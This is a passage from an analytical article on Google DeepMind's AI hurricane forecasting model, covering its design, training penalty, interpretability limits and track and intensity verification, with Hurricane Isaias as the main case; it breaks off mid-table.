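Brian McNoldy and Michael Lowry admire the DeepMind model, but McNoldy told Meszaros that not knowing why it is right makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable. Lowry said AI models can seem like a "black box", whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. He said this was true of bad forecasts as well as good ones.

Bad forecasts matter more in practice than good ones. A forecaster who knows why a model failed can give it less weight when the same conditions return. Without that explanation, the forecaster has only the model's average record to go on.

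Lowry also noted that most developers of these models are software engineers, not meteorologists. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the scientific paper behind the DeepMind model, mostly fits that description, since 23 of its 32 authors did the work at Google. The other nine belong to the NHC, the UK Met Office or a US research institute that works with the NHC, so meteorologists also took part. Two of those nine, Wallace Hogsett and James Franklin, also helped assess the model, so their assessments are not fully independent. Hogsett's company ranked the DeepMind versions first for Isaias, and Franklin compiled the error figures in Lowry's September article.

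### From a picture of the atmosphere to a hurricane track

The model starts from two pictures of the global atmosphere, taken six hours apart, which the European Centre produces from observations. Each picture is a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 km apart. Each point has 83 numbers, including temperature, humidity and wind at 13 levels of the atmosphere. Together, the two pictures give the model some information about how the weather is already changing.

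A neural network then calculates the state of the atmosphere six hours later. It is a long chain of simple calculations with about 180 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. According to *WeatherNext Cyclones*, kashif's description of the open version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the network gathers the grid values onto a coarser mesh of about 41,000 points, combines information across the mesh in 24 rounds, and converts the result back to the grid. In each round, a mesh point can use information from points more than 3,000 km away. The ridge near the Bahamas and the trough over Texas were well within that distance of Isaias.

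The program then drops the older picture, adds the predicted one, and runs the network again. Four steps cover one day, so the full 15-day forecast takes 60.

DeepMind set the parameters by training the network on past weather. For each case the network made two random forecasts, and the training program adjusted the parameters to reduce a penalty. For any one quantity, such as the temperature at one point, the penalty is:

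penalty = ½(|a − y| + |b − y|) − ½|a − b|

Here a and b are the two forecasts and y is the true value. The penalty is zero if the forecasts fall on either side of the truth, and otherwise equals the error of the nearer one. If a storm's winds reached 100 knots, the penalty would be zero for forecasts of 90 and 110, and 10 for forecasts of 80 and 90. The two forecasts often miss on the same side if they vary too little, and are often both far off if they vary too much. The average penalty over many cases is therefore lowest when the spread of the network's forecasts matches the real uncertainty. The penalty contains no law of physics, so any physical realism has to come from the data.

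To make an ensemble, the program draws 32 random numbers at each step and uses them to alter the calculations throughout the network. DeepMind also trained four separate networks, and each produces 250 of the 1,000 members. All the members start from the same two pictures, which DeepMind's researchers treated as exact. Physics-based ensembles usually vary the starting picture as well.

As well as forecasting the weather, the network produces maps of storms. One map shows the probability that a cyclone's centre lies near each point. Others show how strong the winds would be if a storm were there, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots would reach in each quarter of the storm. A separate program, the tracker, follows the peaks in the first map from step to step to get the storm's track, and reads its wind and size at each step from the other maps.

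The model feeds its predicted weather back into the network for the next step, but not the storm values. *Nature* published the referees' reports on *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) with the researchers' replies. One referee objected to this one-way arrangement, arguing that the storm part was a diagnostic add-on to a global weather model and that the paper should not suggest the model simulates a hurricane's inner structure. The researchers reworded the paper to say that the model infers a storm's properties.

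Forecasters use an adjusted version of the result because the European data arrive too late for the NHC's deadline. In the paper's tests, the researchers took the run that started six hours earlier and corrected it with the latest observations of the storm. The NHC handles other late-arriving models in the same way.

### Which version forecast Isaias

Google has released three closely related versions of the model, and the *Nature* paper describes the first. Google released the newest in August 2026, according to its developer guide.

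| Version | In use from | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 2025 hurricane season | Forecasts global weather and tropical cyclones together |
| WeatherNext 2 | October 2025 | Same design, trained separately; also predicts wind 100 metres above ground |
| WeatherNext 3 | August 2026 | Takes in satellite observations directly and starts a new forecast every hour |

The distinction between the first two is unclear. *TCBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for hurricane forecasts, used a version from Weather Lab, Google's public forecast website, under the name "Weathernext 2 Cyclones".

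HurriLab compared forecasts of Isaias from several versions of the model. Neither Meszaros nor AFP identifies which version produced the forecasts they describe. Lowry cited a 1,000-member ensemble on the morning of landfall. Alet and colleagues describe producing 1,000 members in real time with WeatherNext Cyclones, whereas Google's guide to Weather Lab lists 64 members for WeatherNext 3. The ensemble Lowry cited therefore probably used the older WeatherNext Cyclones design. It is less clear which version supplied GDMI, the average that NHC forecasters followed.

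Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's cyclone work, said in an AFP story carried by eNCA that Google has no hurricane-specific model and uses its everyday weather model, pushed to its limits. The name WeatherNext Cyclones seems to contradict him, as does Google's list of open models, which includes "specialized cyclone models".

The researchers first called the model CycloneCast, and told the referees that they had renamed it partly to make clear that it is a global weather model as well as a cyclone model. Alet is right that Google does not run a separate network just for hurricanes, because the network that forecast Isaias also forecasts ordinary weather everywhere else. But it is specialised in that DeepMind trained it on records of nearly 5,000 storms and gave it outputs for their position, strength and size. This did not make its everyday forecasts worse, as they were about as good as those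 of a version the researchers trained without the storm records.

### What a forecaster can check after a miss

A researcher who wants to know why a physics-based model sent Isaias toward Louisiana can examine the model's calculations. It calculates each influence on the wind separately, such as pressure differences, the Earth's rotation and friction, and has its own formulas for the heat that clouds release. If the ridge near the Bahamas grew too slowly in the forecast, the researcher can see which influences slowed its growth. The researcher can also change the cloud formulas and rerun the forecast. If the storm then goes to Florida, the model's handling of clouds is a likely cause of the Louisiana track.

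Some of this is possible with the DeepMind model too. It predicts the whole atmosphere every six hours, so a forecaster can check whether it put the ridge and trough in the right places. A researcher can also change the starting conditions and see how the predicted track changes. A 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's specialised chips, so it is practical to repeat this thousands of times.

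A researcher looking for the cause of an error can trace it no further than a single six-hour step. If the ridge comes out too weak, the model has no separate calculation for cloud heating or friction that the researcher could change. One referee complained of a "general lack of transparency" in the first draft, which omitted details such as the exact design and the number of parameters. Google added those details and released the code and parameters in August, but this does not solve the problem, because the parameters do not come with physical meanings that a meteorologist could check.

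The forecast track is easier to examine than the forecast strength. The researchers ran a conventional tracker, which looks for low pressure and a warm core, on the predicted weather alone. Its position errors closely matched those from the network's own storm maps. A forecaster can therefore usually find the storm in the predicted weather and compare its path with the winds around it.

There is no similar check on strength. A grid with points 28 km apart is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, so the network infers them from the wider pattern. *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind's August announcement of the paper, says it is still an open research question how the model predicts storms so accurately from such coarse data, so the developers share some of McNoldy's puzzlement.

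During peer review, a referee doubted that the model would produce realistic patterns across a whole map, because the training penalty scores each quantity at each place separately. In the researchers' tests, the patterns were mostly realistic, with minor flaws. The researchers called this surprising and left a full investigation of the reason to later work.

Experiments with the training data can still explain a model's general behavior. When the researchers left out the storm records, errors in both position and strength grew, so those records are part of the reason the model does well. In an article that Local 10 published in June, Lowry himself attributed the European AI model's tendency to forecast hurricanes that are too weak largely to its coarse training data, in which storms tend to lose strength too quickly. His remark to Meszaros that nobody knows why AI models go wrong is therefore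 too broad, and fits a single forecast much better than a repeated error.

### Trust from testing

Forecasters can learn when to trust a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened, even if they do not know how it works. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, 2024) applied the NHC's standard verification procedure to early AI models' forecasts of storms from May to November 2023. Their track forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best established models. Their intensity forecasts were worse than those of the simplest statistical models, because the AI models almost always weakened storms, especially in the first 24 hours. These results gave forecasters reason to take the track forecasts seriously and distrust the intensity forecasts.

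The NHC relied on the same kind of evidence during Isaias. Papin's stated reason for leaning on GDMI and HCCA was their performance this year, not how either works.

Testing AI models on past storms requires an extra precaution, since a model may do well simply because the storm was in its training data. DeepMind's researchers therefore trained a new version for each test year, using only earlier data. For 2023, for example, they tested a version trained on data up to the end of 2022. A live forecast avoids the problem, since no one could have trained a model on Isaias before it happened.

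Test results are a less reliable guide to a model's accuracy when a storm is unlike those in the test. This is somewhat less of a problem for a physics-based model, because the laws of motion still hold in unprecedented weather, although its approximate formulas for clouds may not. Experiments are needed to show whether an AI model has learned relationships that hold as widely.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026), an outside study, compares three AI models, including one that uses DeepMind's method, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, and examines how wind and pressure were related in the predicted storms. The results suggest that AI models can capture physical relationships that remain useful well beyond typical weather. The study also found weaknesses particular to each model, and signs that data from the first stage of training still influenced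 the forecasts. How the models learn these physical relationships remains to be studied.

Physics-based models can also fail in ways that are hard to trace. In 2025 the American Global Forecast System had its worst year for hurricane forecasts in more than two decades. Lowry put much of this down to Hurricane Melissa, which the model wrongly predicted would turn away before reaching Jamaica. Melissa alone raised the model's Atlantic track errors by 20 to 30% at four to seven days. Knowing which forecast was bad does not show which part of the model was at fault. Clouds, winds and ocean affect one another at every step, so a fault in one formula can appear as an error somewhere else, and two faults can offset each other and go unnoticed for years.

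Forecasters on duty do not have time to investigate how a model reached its forecast before the next advisory. During a storm, a physics-based model is almost as much of a black box to them as an AI model. The difference matters more to developers, who can spend the winter testing a physics-based model one process at a time.

### How AI models depend on physics-based ones

Dan Brown's point that physics-based models built the baseline for AI training applies to DeepMind's model. Its main training data come from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather. To make ERA5, the centre runs a 2016 physics-based model and adjusts it to fit the observations in each 12-hour window. Where observations are missing, the reconstruction relies on the model's estimate. DeepMind trained its network on ERA5 data covering 1979 to early 2018, then on the centre's more recent operational data.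 The network therefore learned from data that largely follow physical equations, although its developers never gave it those equations.

AI models also depend on the European Centre each time they make a forecast. Bryan Norcross, a hurricane specialist at Fox Weather, told Kearney (2026) in *How AI could help save lives this hurricane season* that DeepMind's model and most other AI models use the Centre's data assimilation, the step that turns observations into a starting picture of the atmosphere. He considers that system the best.

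The European Centre's physics-based ensemble starts from much the same estimate of the atmosphere as the DeepMind model, with small variations, yet it put Isaias's landfall too far west and at least a day late. DeepMind's advantage over that ensemble therefore probably came more from how each model predicted changes in the atmosphere than from better starting data. WeatherNext 3 is a partial exception, because it also uses satellite data directly.

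Alet described a similar division of labour to Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, an interview on Google's website. In his view, physics-based models are very good at describing the past and present, and AI is better at using their data to predict the future. If he is right, an AI model could replace the forecasting step, but weather centres would still need physics-based models to prepare its data.

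*WeatherNext 3*, the paper on Google's newest version, acknowledges that an AI model takes on any bias in its starting picture of the weather. Using satellite data directly is meant to reduce this problem. Norcross expects the next big advance to be AI that does the data assimilation itself, which would need testing against current methods.

The DeepMind model also draws on human forecasters' work. Its researchers told the referees that some NHC forecasters had asked them to build future versions without the NHC's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists. Those forecasters wanted an independent assessment of whether a storm had formed, which a model cannot provide if it uses their judgement as an input.

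## How much better was the track forecast?

News reports and analyses credit the DeepMind model with three separate successes in forecasting Isaias. AFP wrote that its forecasts showed a possible tropical cyclone a week before one formed. NPR reported that it pointed to the western Panhandle from the beginning. HurriLab, Wallace Hogsett's company, found that the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. The evidence for these successes differs a great deal, though people often treat them as one achievement.

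### What the model predicted, and when

The depression formed on 6 October, so AFP's claim, carried by eNCA, must refer to forecasts from about 29 September. AFP gives neither a source nor a probability. The probability matters because the model can produce 1,000 forecasts at a time. If a storm developed in the Gulf in 20 of them, someone could fairly say the model had shown that a storm was possible, but its forecast would have been a 2% chance. A reader would also need to know how often the model gave the same chance and no storm followed.

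The NHC tests its own formation forecasts in this way. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC's review of the 2025 season, compares 664 Atlantic outlooks with what happened. When forecasters gave a 10 to 30% chance of a storm forming within seven days, storms formed somewhat more often than predicted.

The paper on the DeepMind model focused on storms that already existed. One referee noted in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the first draft discussed storm formation without evaluating it and gave little evidence for forecasts beyond five days. AFP's claim may well be true, but one storm is weak evidence of skill at predicting formation, and the claim does not concern the track.

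NPR's claim does concern the track. Meszaros wrote that the model had the track correct "right out of the gate", but gave no dates or positions for the early forecasts. Lowry described a wider area, with the AI models as a group leaning toward coastal Alabama or the Panhandle.

Other evidence supports the looser claim that the model's forecasts tended toward the eastern side throughout. EconoTimes reported that the DeepMind average already lay east of the official track on the morning of 7 October, less than a day after the first advisory. HurriLab found that the model's errors were very low at every forecast time, which would be very unlikely if its early forecasts had gone to Louisiana.

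HurriLab's finding about the time of landfall is the most specific. The storm was moving at about 30 km an hour at landfall, so a three-hour timing error equals roughly 90 km along its path. The DeepMind model's average three-day track error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 123 km. The Isaias forecast was therefore good even for this model but not extraordinary, and it stood out because the physics-based ensembles did so badly.

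### HurriLab's ranking

HurriLab compared ensemble forecasts of Isaias with preliminary positions of the storm. The current versions of the DeepMind model nearly tied for first place. The European Centre's AI ensemble came next, followed by the AI ensemble version of the American Global Forecast System. The European and American physics-based ensembles, which predicted landfall too late and too far west, came last, with track errors more than double the five-year average.

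Lowry does not say which average this is. If it is the average error of the NHC's official forecasts for 2020 to 2024, which was 166 km at three days, the physics-based ensembles' three-day forecasts missed by more than 330 km, about the distance from Destin to New Orleans. If it is the models' own average, the misses were probably larger, because these models are usually less accurate than the official forecast.

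Some of this error came from timing. A forecast can have the right path and still have a large track error if its timing is wrong. On Thursday morning Isaias was moving at only 8 knots, but even at that speed a storm covers about 355 km in a day. So the late landfall and the doubled track errors are partly the same mistake.

Isaias also seems to have been harder to forecast than most storms. The official forecast of 8 October was off by about 115 km at roughly 40 hours, while the NHC's average error for 2020 to 2024 was 85 km at 36 hours and 109 km at 48 hours.

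### How the fair energy score works

HurriLab ranked the ensembles by their fair energy score, which takes account of every member and not just the average. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* uses the same measure for track. The formula is:

score = mean distance of the members from the true position − ½ × mean distance between pairs of members

Lower scores are better. The table gives three invented ensembles, each with three members that all lie west of the storm on a single line. Distances are in kilometres.

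| Members' distances from the storm | Mean distance from the storm | Half the mean distance between pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 150, 250, 350 | 250 | 66.7 | 183.3 |
| 240, 250, 260 | 250 | 6.7 | 243.3 |

In the top row, the pairs of members are 20, 20 and 40 km apart. The mean distance is 26.7 km, and half of that is 13.3 km.

The other two ensembles are both centred 250 km from the storm, but the tighter one scores much worse. Its members agree almost perfectly, so a forecaster would have had little reason to doubt the predicted position. The wider ensemble shows that the position is uncertain, and one of its members comes within 150 km of the storm.

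Lowry fairly describes the score as weighing track error and how closely the members agree, but agreement improves the score only when the members agree on roughly the right place. If a large ensemble has a bell-shaped spread centred exactly on the storm, its score in one dimension is about 0.23 times its standard deviation, so halving the spread halves the score. When the members surround the storm, extra spread increases their distances from it by more than the formula subtracts for spread.

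The score is called "fair" because a large ensemble gains no advantage from its size alone. It leaves out the pairing of each member with itself, which a simpler version of the score includes at a distance of zero. With three members, these self-pairs would be a third of all pairs. They would cut the amount subtracted in the top row from 13.3 to 8.9 km and so raise the score from 16.7 to 21.1. With 1,000 members, they would make almost no difference.

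DeepMind trained its model with a penalty that uses the same formula, applied to two forecasts of a single number. This might favour the model slightly over physics-based ensembles, which were not trained to minimise such a score. But the choice of score does not explain the result, because DeepMind's versions also came first when HurriLab measured errors in landfall position by distance and errors in landfall time in hours.

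### The NHC's figures for 2025

A season's results show the size of the model's advantage better than one storm does. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the official forecast with a range of models, using only cases where all of them had produced a forecast. The table gives average Atlantic track errors, converted from nautical miles to kilometres. The last column gives the errors for the European Centre's single physics-based forecast.

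| Time ahead | Number of forecasts | DeepMind average (GDMI) | Official forecast | HCCA | European physics-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 170 | 49 | 58 | 58 | 70 |
| 2 days | 135 | 77 | 91 | 97 | 121 |
| 3 days | 103 | 123 | 151 | 162 | 190 |
| 4 days | 78 | 207 | 211 | 219 | 234 |
| 5 days | 59 | 321 | 312 | 301 | 323 |

GDMI's track errors were 4% smaller than the official forecast's at 12 hours and 15 to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. The NHC's review describes GDMI as slightly better over the whole period, which is accurate for 12 hours but understates the later difference, a substantial margin over some of the world's most experienced hurricane forecasters.

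The mild wording may come from the way the NHC presents its results. It charts skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the habits of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline's error at three days was 544 km, which gives GDMI a skill of 77% and the official forecast 72%. The average difference of 28 km in error appears as a gap of only five points on a skill chart.

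At four days, GDMI was only 2% better than the official forecast, and at five days it was 3% worse, while the HCCA blend did best. The claim that GDMI was the most accurate of 2025 therefore holds in the Atlantic only up to about four days ahead.

Google's claim of an extra day of warning is well supported at shorter range when GDMI is compared with the European physics-based forecast. GDMI's error at three days was almost the same as the European forecast's at two. Compared with the official forecast, GDMI's gain at three days was only about nine hours. At five days, GDMI and the European forecast had nearly the same error.

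GDMI had an advantage over the European forecast in the table because it is an average of many ensemble members, whose random errors partly cancel, while the European forecast is a single run. The average of the American physics-based ensemble is a fairer comparison. Its three-day error was 186 km, and GDMI's was still about a third smaller.

The 103 three-day forecasts came from at most 11 named storms, because the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms of the season, when GDMI was not yet available. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the 103 forecasts provide less evidence than 103 independent ones would.

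In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was marginally better than GDMI at 12 and 24 hours, but GDMI was 14% better at three days, 27% at four and 22% at five. There were 87, 66 and 49 forecasts at those three ranges, and the comparison leaves out the first five storms. GDMI did better at those ranges even though the NHC set accuracy records in the basin that year for forecasts from one to five days ahead.

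### Franklin's figures for 2026

The most striking number in the praise for the model is its 30% advantage over the official forecast at five days. It comes from James Franklin's figures for 2026, which run to 6 September and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. WPLG published the figures but does not say in its text how many forecasts they cover.

No hurricane had formed in the Atlantic by then, while the Pacific was heading for what AFP called a record number of hurricanes. So most of the five-day forecasts probably came from the Pacific, where GDMI already had a large long-range advantage in 2025. Combining the NHC's two sets of 2025 forecasts gives an advantage of only 6% at five days. The rise to 30% could reflect a better model, a larger share of Pacific storms, or both.

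Isaias was a Gulf storm with three days' notice, so the Atlantic results for one to three days are more relevant to it than the 30% figure. In Franklin's updated figures from October, the DeepMind model was still more accurate than the official track forecast in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

### The tests in the *Nature* paper

DeepMind's researchers tested their model on storms from 2023 and 2024. EconoTimes reports that its five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, 38% less than the 370 km for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble.

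The live results for 2025 support this 38% improvement in the eastern Pacific but not in the Atlantic. GDMI's five-day error was 36% smaller than that of the European physics-based forecast in the eastern Pacific, but almost the same in the Atlantic. There were only 59 Atlantic forecasts at that range, so a few bad ones for a single storm could have removed the advantage. The Atlantic result is therefore too weak to reject the paper's finding, but it is a reason not to expect a 38% improvement in every season and ocean.

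The three-day results agree more closely. Google DeepMind's summary of the paper gives the model's average position error as around 100 km for 2023 to 2025. The combined figure for the NHC's Atlantic and eastern Pacific forecasts in 2025 is 105 km.

Like the NHC, the paper scores only cases where every model predicted a storm, so that all the models are compared on the same cases. A referee warned in the *Peer Review File* that this greatly favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms and do well on the few they predict. The referee asked the researchers to report how often each system predicted the storms that occurred.

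In an outside study, Chalumeau and Renard, of the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, examined storms around the world that reached hurricane strength in 2025. For each storm, they took one forecast from each ensemble, started about 12 hours before the first recorded wind speed. On average, 79% of DeepMind's members contained the storm, against 66% of the European physics-based members, so DeepMind's method was the less cautious of the two in this test.

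The study also scored the position forecasts without using the ensemble's average. The researchers turned the members' positions into a smooth probability map and checked how much probability the map assigned to the storm's actual location. They had enough members to do this for 41 of the 53 storms, and DeepMind's method beat the physics-based ensemble on about 37 of those. Based on the difference in average scores, it typically assigned the true location about two and a half times as much probability as the physics-based ensemble did.

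The forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 show why the average alone can mislead. The physics-based members split into several groups with different tracks. If half of an ensemble's members had predicted that Isaias would hit Louisiana and the other half Florida, their average would have put landfall near Alabama, where no member had predicted it. GDMI is also an average, so forecasters who use it need to look at the individual members as well.

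### Other AI models

DeepMind's lead over other AI models is less certain than its lead over physics-based ones. The European AI ensemble came second for Isaias, but Franklin's 2026 figures include neither of the European Centre's models, so they don't show whether DeepMind's model is the best available. According to WPLG, the European AI model's track forecasts in 2025 were about as good as DeepMind's.

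The European Centre (ECMWF) found the same kind of improvement in its own models. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes its AI system as substantially better than its physics-based one at predicting the location and track of tropical cyclones. Much of the improvement seen with Isaias may therefore be available from good AI models in general. A user who switched from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble to its AI ensemble would have gained much of the benefit without using Google's model.

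In the study by Chalumeau and Renard, the newer DeepMind method's closest competitor was GenCast, an earlier model from Google DeepMind. The newer method beat GenCast on about 25 of the 41 storms and the physics-based ensemble on 37. GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on about 32. The physics-based ensemble was the best of the three for only about three storms.

Other researchers have found room to improve how the DeepMind model converts its weather forecast into a storm track. Wang and Chen (2026), in *TC-Next*, trained an AI system on another Google model's forecasts for the western Pacific, then applied it to the DeepMind model's weather forecasts for the 2025 season there without retraining. The system, which also uses infrared satellite images, had an average track error lower than or comparable to that of the DeepMind model's own tracker from 6 to 24 hours ahead. Because both relied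 on DeepMind's predicted weather, the result suggests that some of the remaining short-range error comes from locating the storm in that weather, or from leaving out satellite information that could help.

### What one storm can show

Isaias provided very few forecasts to check. The NHC times each forecast from the official start of its six-hour cycle, three hours before it issues the advisory. By that method, only two three-day forecasts, those starting at 1 p.m. and 7 p.m. Central time on 6 October, had target times before landfall. HurriLab could also use model runs from before the depression formed, but they all involved the same ridge, trough and turn. If a model predicted that turn well, most of its forecasts would look good.

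The model's advantage also varies widely between storms. For Hurricane Melissa in 2025, slides from NOAA, the agency that includes the NHC, rate GDMI as comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast and well ahead of every other individual model. The official forecast was excellent, with a track error of about 20 km four days before landfall.

Hurricane Imelda, in September 2025, was more like Isaias. At one stage most models predicted landfall in the Carolinas, while DeepMind's consistently predicted a sharp turn out to sea, which is what happened. But Jeff Berardelli, a television meteorologist whom Kearney quotes, pointed out that the Canadian, German and European AI models generally predicted the turn too. The forecasts therefore did not divide cleanly between AI and physics-based models.

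Isaias attracted attention because the models predicted different tracks. When they all predict similar tracks, no model can be much more accurate than the others, and few people write about the result. Storms that become known for such differences therefore tend to have a larger gap than usual between the best and worst models, so the gap for Isaias should not be used as an estimate of the average. The gap is still important because the choice of model matters most to people on the coast during these storms.

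Errors in the preliminary positions are a smaller problem. After a season, the NHC reviews the observations and produces a smoothed record of each storm's path, in which positions can differ from the operational ones by 5 to 10 miles or more. A change of that size could reorder the nearly tied DeepMind versions, but it could not close a gap of hundreds of kilometres between them and the physics-based ensembles.

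Most of the people who measured the model's accuracy have some connection with it. Hogsett told Kearney in May, while still at the NHC, that the centre had "partnered directly with Google DeepMind" to develop the model, and AFP reported that the NHC has an agreement with Google to work on its models. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, the first two names on the NHC's 2025 review, co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did Hogsett and Franklin.

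These connections could influence which results people emphasise, but they are unlikely to have changed the results themselves, because the NHC publishes its forecasts and the final storm positions, so other people can check the errors. The NHC's staff also had a reason to favour their own forecasts, yet their review includes the figures in which GDMI beat them. The study by Chalumeau and Renard, which has no authors from Google or the NHC, also ranked DeepMind's method above the European physics-based ensemble, using a different score and storms from around the world.

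## Did the model predict the storm's strength as well as its path?

The main reservation about the DeepMind model's forecast of Isaias concerns intensity. Brennan told Meszaros that the model predicted the storm's path best but predicted its strength less well than the NHC's blended forecast. The NHC's forecast is hard to beat because specialists start from the best available models and adjust the result using measurements from aircraft.

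A photo caption in the same NPR story leaves out the blend. It says the model beat physics-based models on the path but "didn't do as well" on strength, so a reader could conclude that the physics-based models predicted strength better. The global ones probably didn't, since Lowry reported that they pointed to a weaker storm than the AI models did, and Isaias turned out stronger than even the NHC expected on Thursday morning.

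Brennan gave no figure for the model's error and did not say whether it forecast winds that were too strong or too weak. There appear to be no published figures on either point. The HurriLab results that Lowry described cover the storm's position and the time of landfall.

### The intensity forecasts for Isaias

In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) from 4 a.m. on Thursday 8 October, Papin called the intensity forecast "somewhat tricky" because warm water and moist air favoured strengthening while wind shear hindered it.

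Papin started from 70 knots and forecast 85 by 1 p.m. that day, 95 by 1 a.m. Friday and 90 by 1 p.m. Friday. The 95-knot peak was just below major-hurricane strength and near the top of the range of model forecasts, close to HCCA and GDMI.

Isaias peaked at 120 mph, or about 105 knots, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), so the peak in Papin's figures was about 10 knots too low. The error was slightly larger, about 13 knots, at 7:20 a.m. on Friday, when the NHC reported the 120 mph winds. Interpolating between Papin's two nearest figures gives about 92 knots for that time.

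The forecast looks much better at landfall. Isaias came ashore with winds of 105 mph, about 90 knots, matching Papin's forecast for early that afternoon. Papin also correctly expected some weakening near the coast. But the storm peaked higher than Papin forecast and then probably weakened more, by about 15 knots in all, so the two errors largely cancelled at landfall.

GDMI was close to Papin's 95 knots, so on Thursday morning the DeepMind average was probably somewhat too low as well, though less so than most other forecasts. The ensemble that Lowry cited on Friday morning may have been too high, because it kept Isaias near its peak until the last few hours, whereas the storm dropped to Category 2 that afternoon. HAFS overshot by more, since Category 4 starts at 113 knots. These comparisons do not show whether the DeepMind model mostly overestimated or underestimated the wind over the whole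 storm.

Isaias also provided few forecasts to compare. The NHC issued 13 full forecasts before landfall, and only ten of their one-day predictions were for times before landfall. Forecasters estimate intensity from scattered measurements and round it to the nearest 5 knots. If the DeepMind average and the blend differed by only 2 or 3 knots, we could not tell from this storm which method is better.

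### Why strength is harder to predict than path

Kate Musgrave, a scientist at Colorado State University's Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA), told Michigan Public that earlier AI models could predict a hurricane's path but not its strength because global models are good at representing the broad winds that steer it. Strength depends on what happens in and around the eyewall, a much smaller area.

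A hurricane gets its energy from the sea. Water evaporates into the air flowing toward the centre, then condenses in the eyewall and releases heat. This lowers the pressure at the centre, so air flows in faster and more water evaporates. Because of this feedback, a small difference in the eyewall can become a large difference in wind speed within a day. Shear disrupts the process by letting drier air into the storm's core. On Thursday, Papin had to judge whether an eyewall that came and went would hold together.

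A storm's strongest winds often lie only 20 to 50 km from its centre. The DeepMind model's grid points are 28 km apart, so only one or two cover that distance, and some of the peak wind strength is lost. The model was trained mainly on ERA5, which is known to underestimate the winds in strong cyclones. Chalumeau and Renard examined 125 cyclones from 2021 to 2023, all of which reached at least 64 knots at some stage. In ERA5, their highest winds averaged only 16.6 metres per second (about 32 knots), which is below tropical-storm strength, though that average includes the storms' weaker stages.

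Specialised models such as HAFS use a much finer grid that moves with the storm. Local 10 credits these models with much of the slow progress in intensity forecasting over the past 15 years. The DeepMind model relies instead on what it learned from records of past storms.

A storm's strength depends partly on its path and speed, which determine how long it spends over warm water and in strong shear. A slower Isaias would have spent longer in the strong shear near the coast, which may help explain why the physics-based forecasts that moved the storm too slowly also made it too weak. But Chalumeau and Renard found that track and intensity errors were only moderately correlated across ensemble members, so a model can predict a hurricane's path accurately and still get its winds badly wrong.

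### How averaging hides rapid strengthening

In August 2025, when the DeepMind model was new, Lowry warned in an article for Local 10 that an AI model could completely miss rapid intensification. Developers train such models to keep their errors small, which tends to smooth out sudden changes.

Suppose a storm has an 80% chance of having 80-knot winds tomorrow and a 20% chance of strengthening to 120 knots. If a training program penalises the square of the error, the best single forecast is the average:

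0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 120 = 88 knots

If a storm has a four-in-five chance of 80-knot winds and a one-in-five chance of 120-knot winds, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 88 knots, which matches neither outcome. A forecast of 120 knots would be right one time in five, but its average squared error would be five times as large. If the penalty is the size of the error instead of its square, the best forecast is 80 knots, which doesn't reflect the chance of rapid strengthening at all.

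An ensemble can include both outcomes. Ideally, 200 of 1,000 members would forecast 120 knots and the other 800 would forecast 80. DeepMind's training penalty favours this kind of realistic spread of forecasts, so Lowry's warning applies more strongly to AI models that produce a single forecast.

But averaging the members smooths the forecast again. GDMI is such an average, and in this example it would be 88 knots even if the ensemble were perfect. A forecaster who looked only at GDMI would see slight strengthening and miss the one-in-five chance of a Category 4 hurricane shown by the members. Brennan did not say whether the comparison for Isaias used GDMI.

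More ensemble members make rare outcomes easier to detect. If an outcome has a 1% chance in the model, an ensemble of 50, the size DeepMind used in 2025, has about a 40% chance of including it at least once. An ensemble of 1,000 would include it about ten times. Google DeepMind cites rapid intensification as one reason for the larger ensemble. Google and NOAA are also testing these members in forecasts of the probability of damaging winds at particular places. Those forecasts currently use 1,000 scenarios from a statistical program.

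Adding ensemble members cannot correct a model that underestimates the chance of rapid strengthening. Chalumeau and Renard compared DeepMind's gridded wind forecasts with the European Centre's analyses and found that the spread of the forecasts still did not fully match the real uncertainty.

Isaias intensified rapidly. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional definition of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The NHC estimated that Isaias's winds rose from about 40 knots at 10 a.m. on Wednesday to 70 knots at 4 a.m. on Thursday, a rise of 30 knots in 18 hours.

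According to NOAA figures that Local 10 published, the DeepMind ensemble was the best system in 2025 for predicting the chance of rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but it did poorly at shorter range. This is probably because a storm's strength over the next day depends heavily on the current state of its core, which the model's coarse starting data barely capture. Google updated its tracking program in September 2025, which may have affected the figures.

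Isaias began to strengthen rapidly within about a day of the first advisory, so many of the forecasts for it were short-range. This could explain why specialists with aircraft data did better than the model, but confirming it would require the model's errors for each forecast.

### The model's intensity record in 2025

Allen and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and the European Centre, compared intensity forecasts for 2025. The table shows results for the DeepMind ensemble average and the NHC's official forecast. Errors are in knots, averaged over forecasts for 12 or more hours ahead. A negative bias means the forecasts underestimated intensity on average.

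| Forecasts compared | DeepMind error | Official error | DeepMind bias | Official bias |
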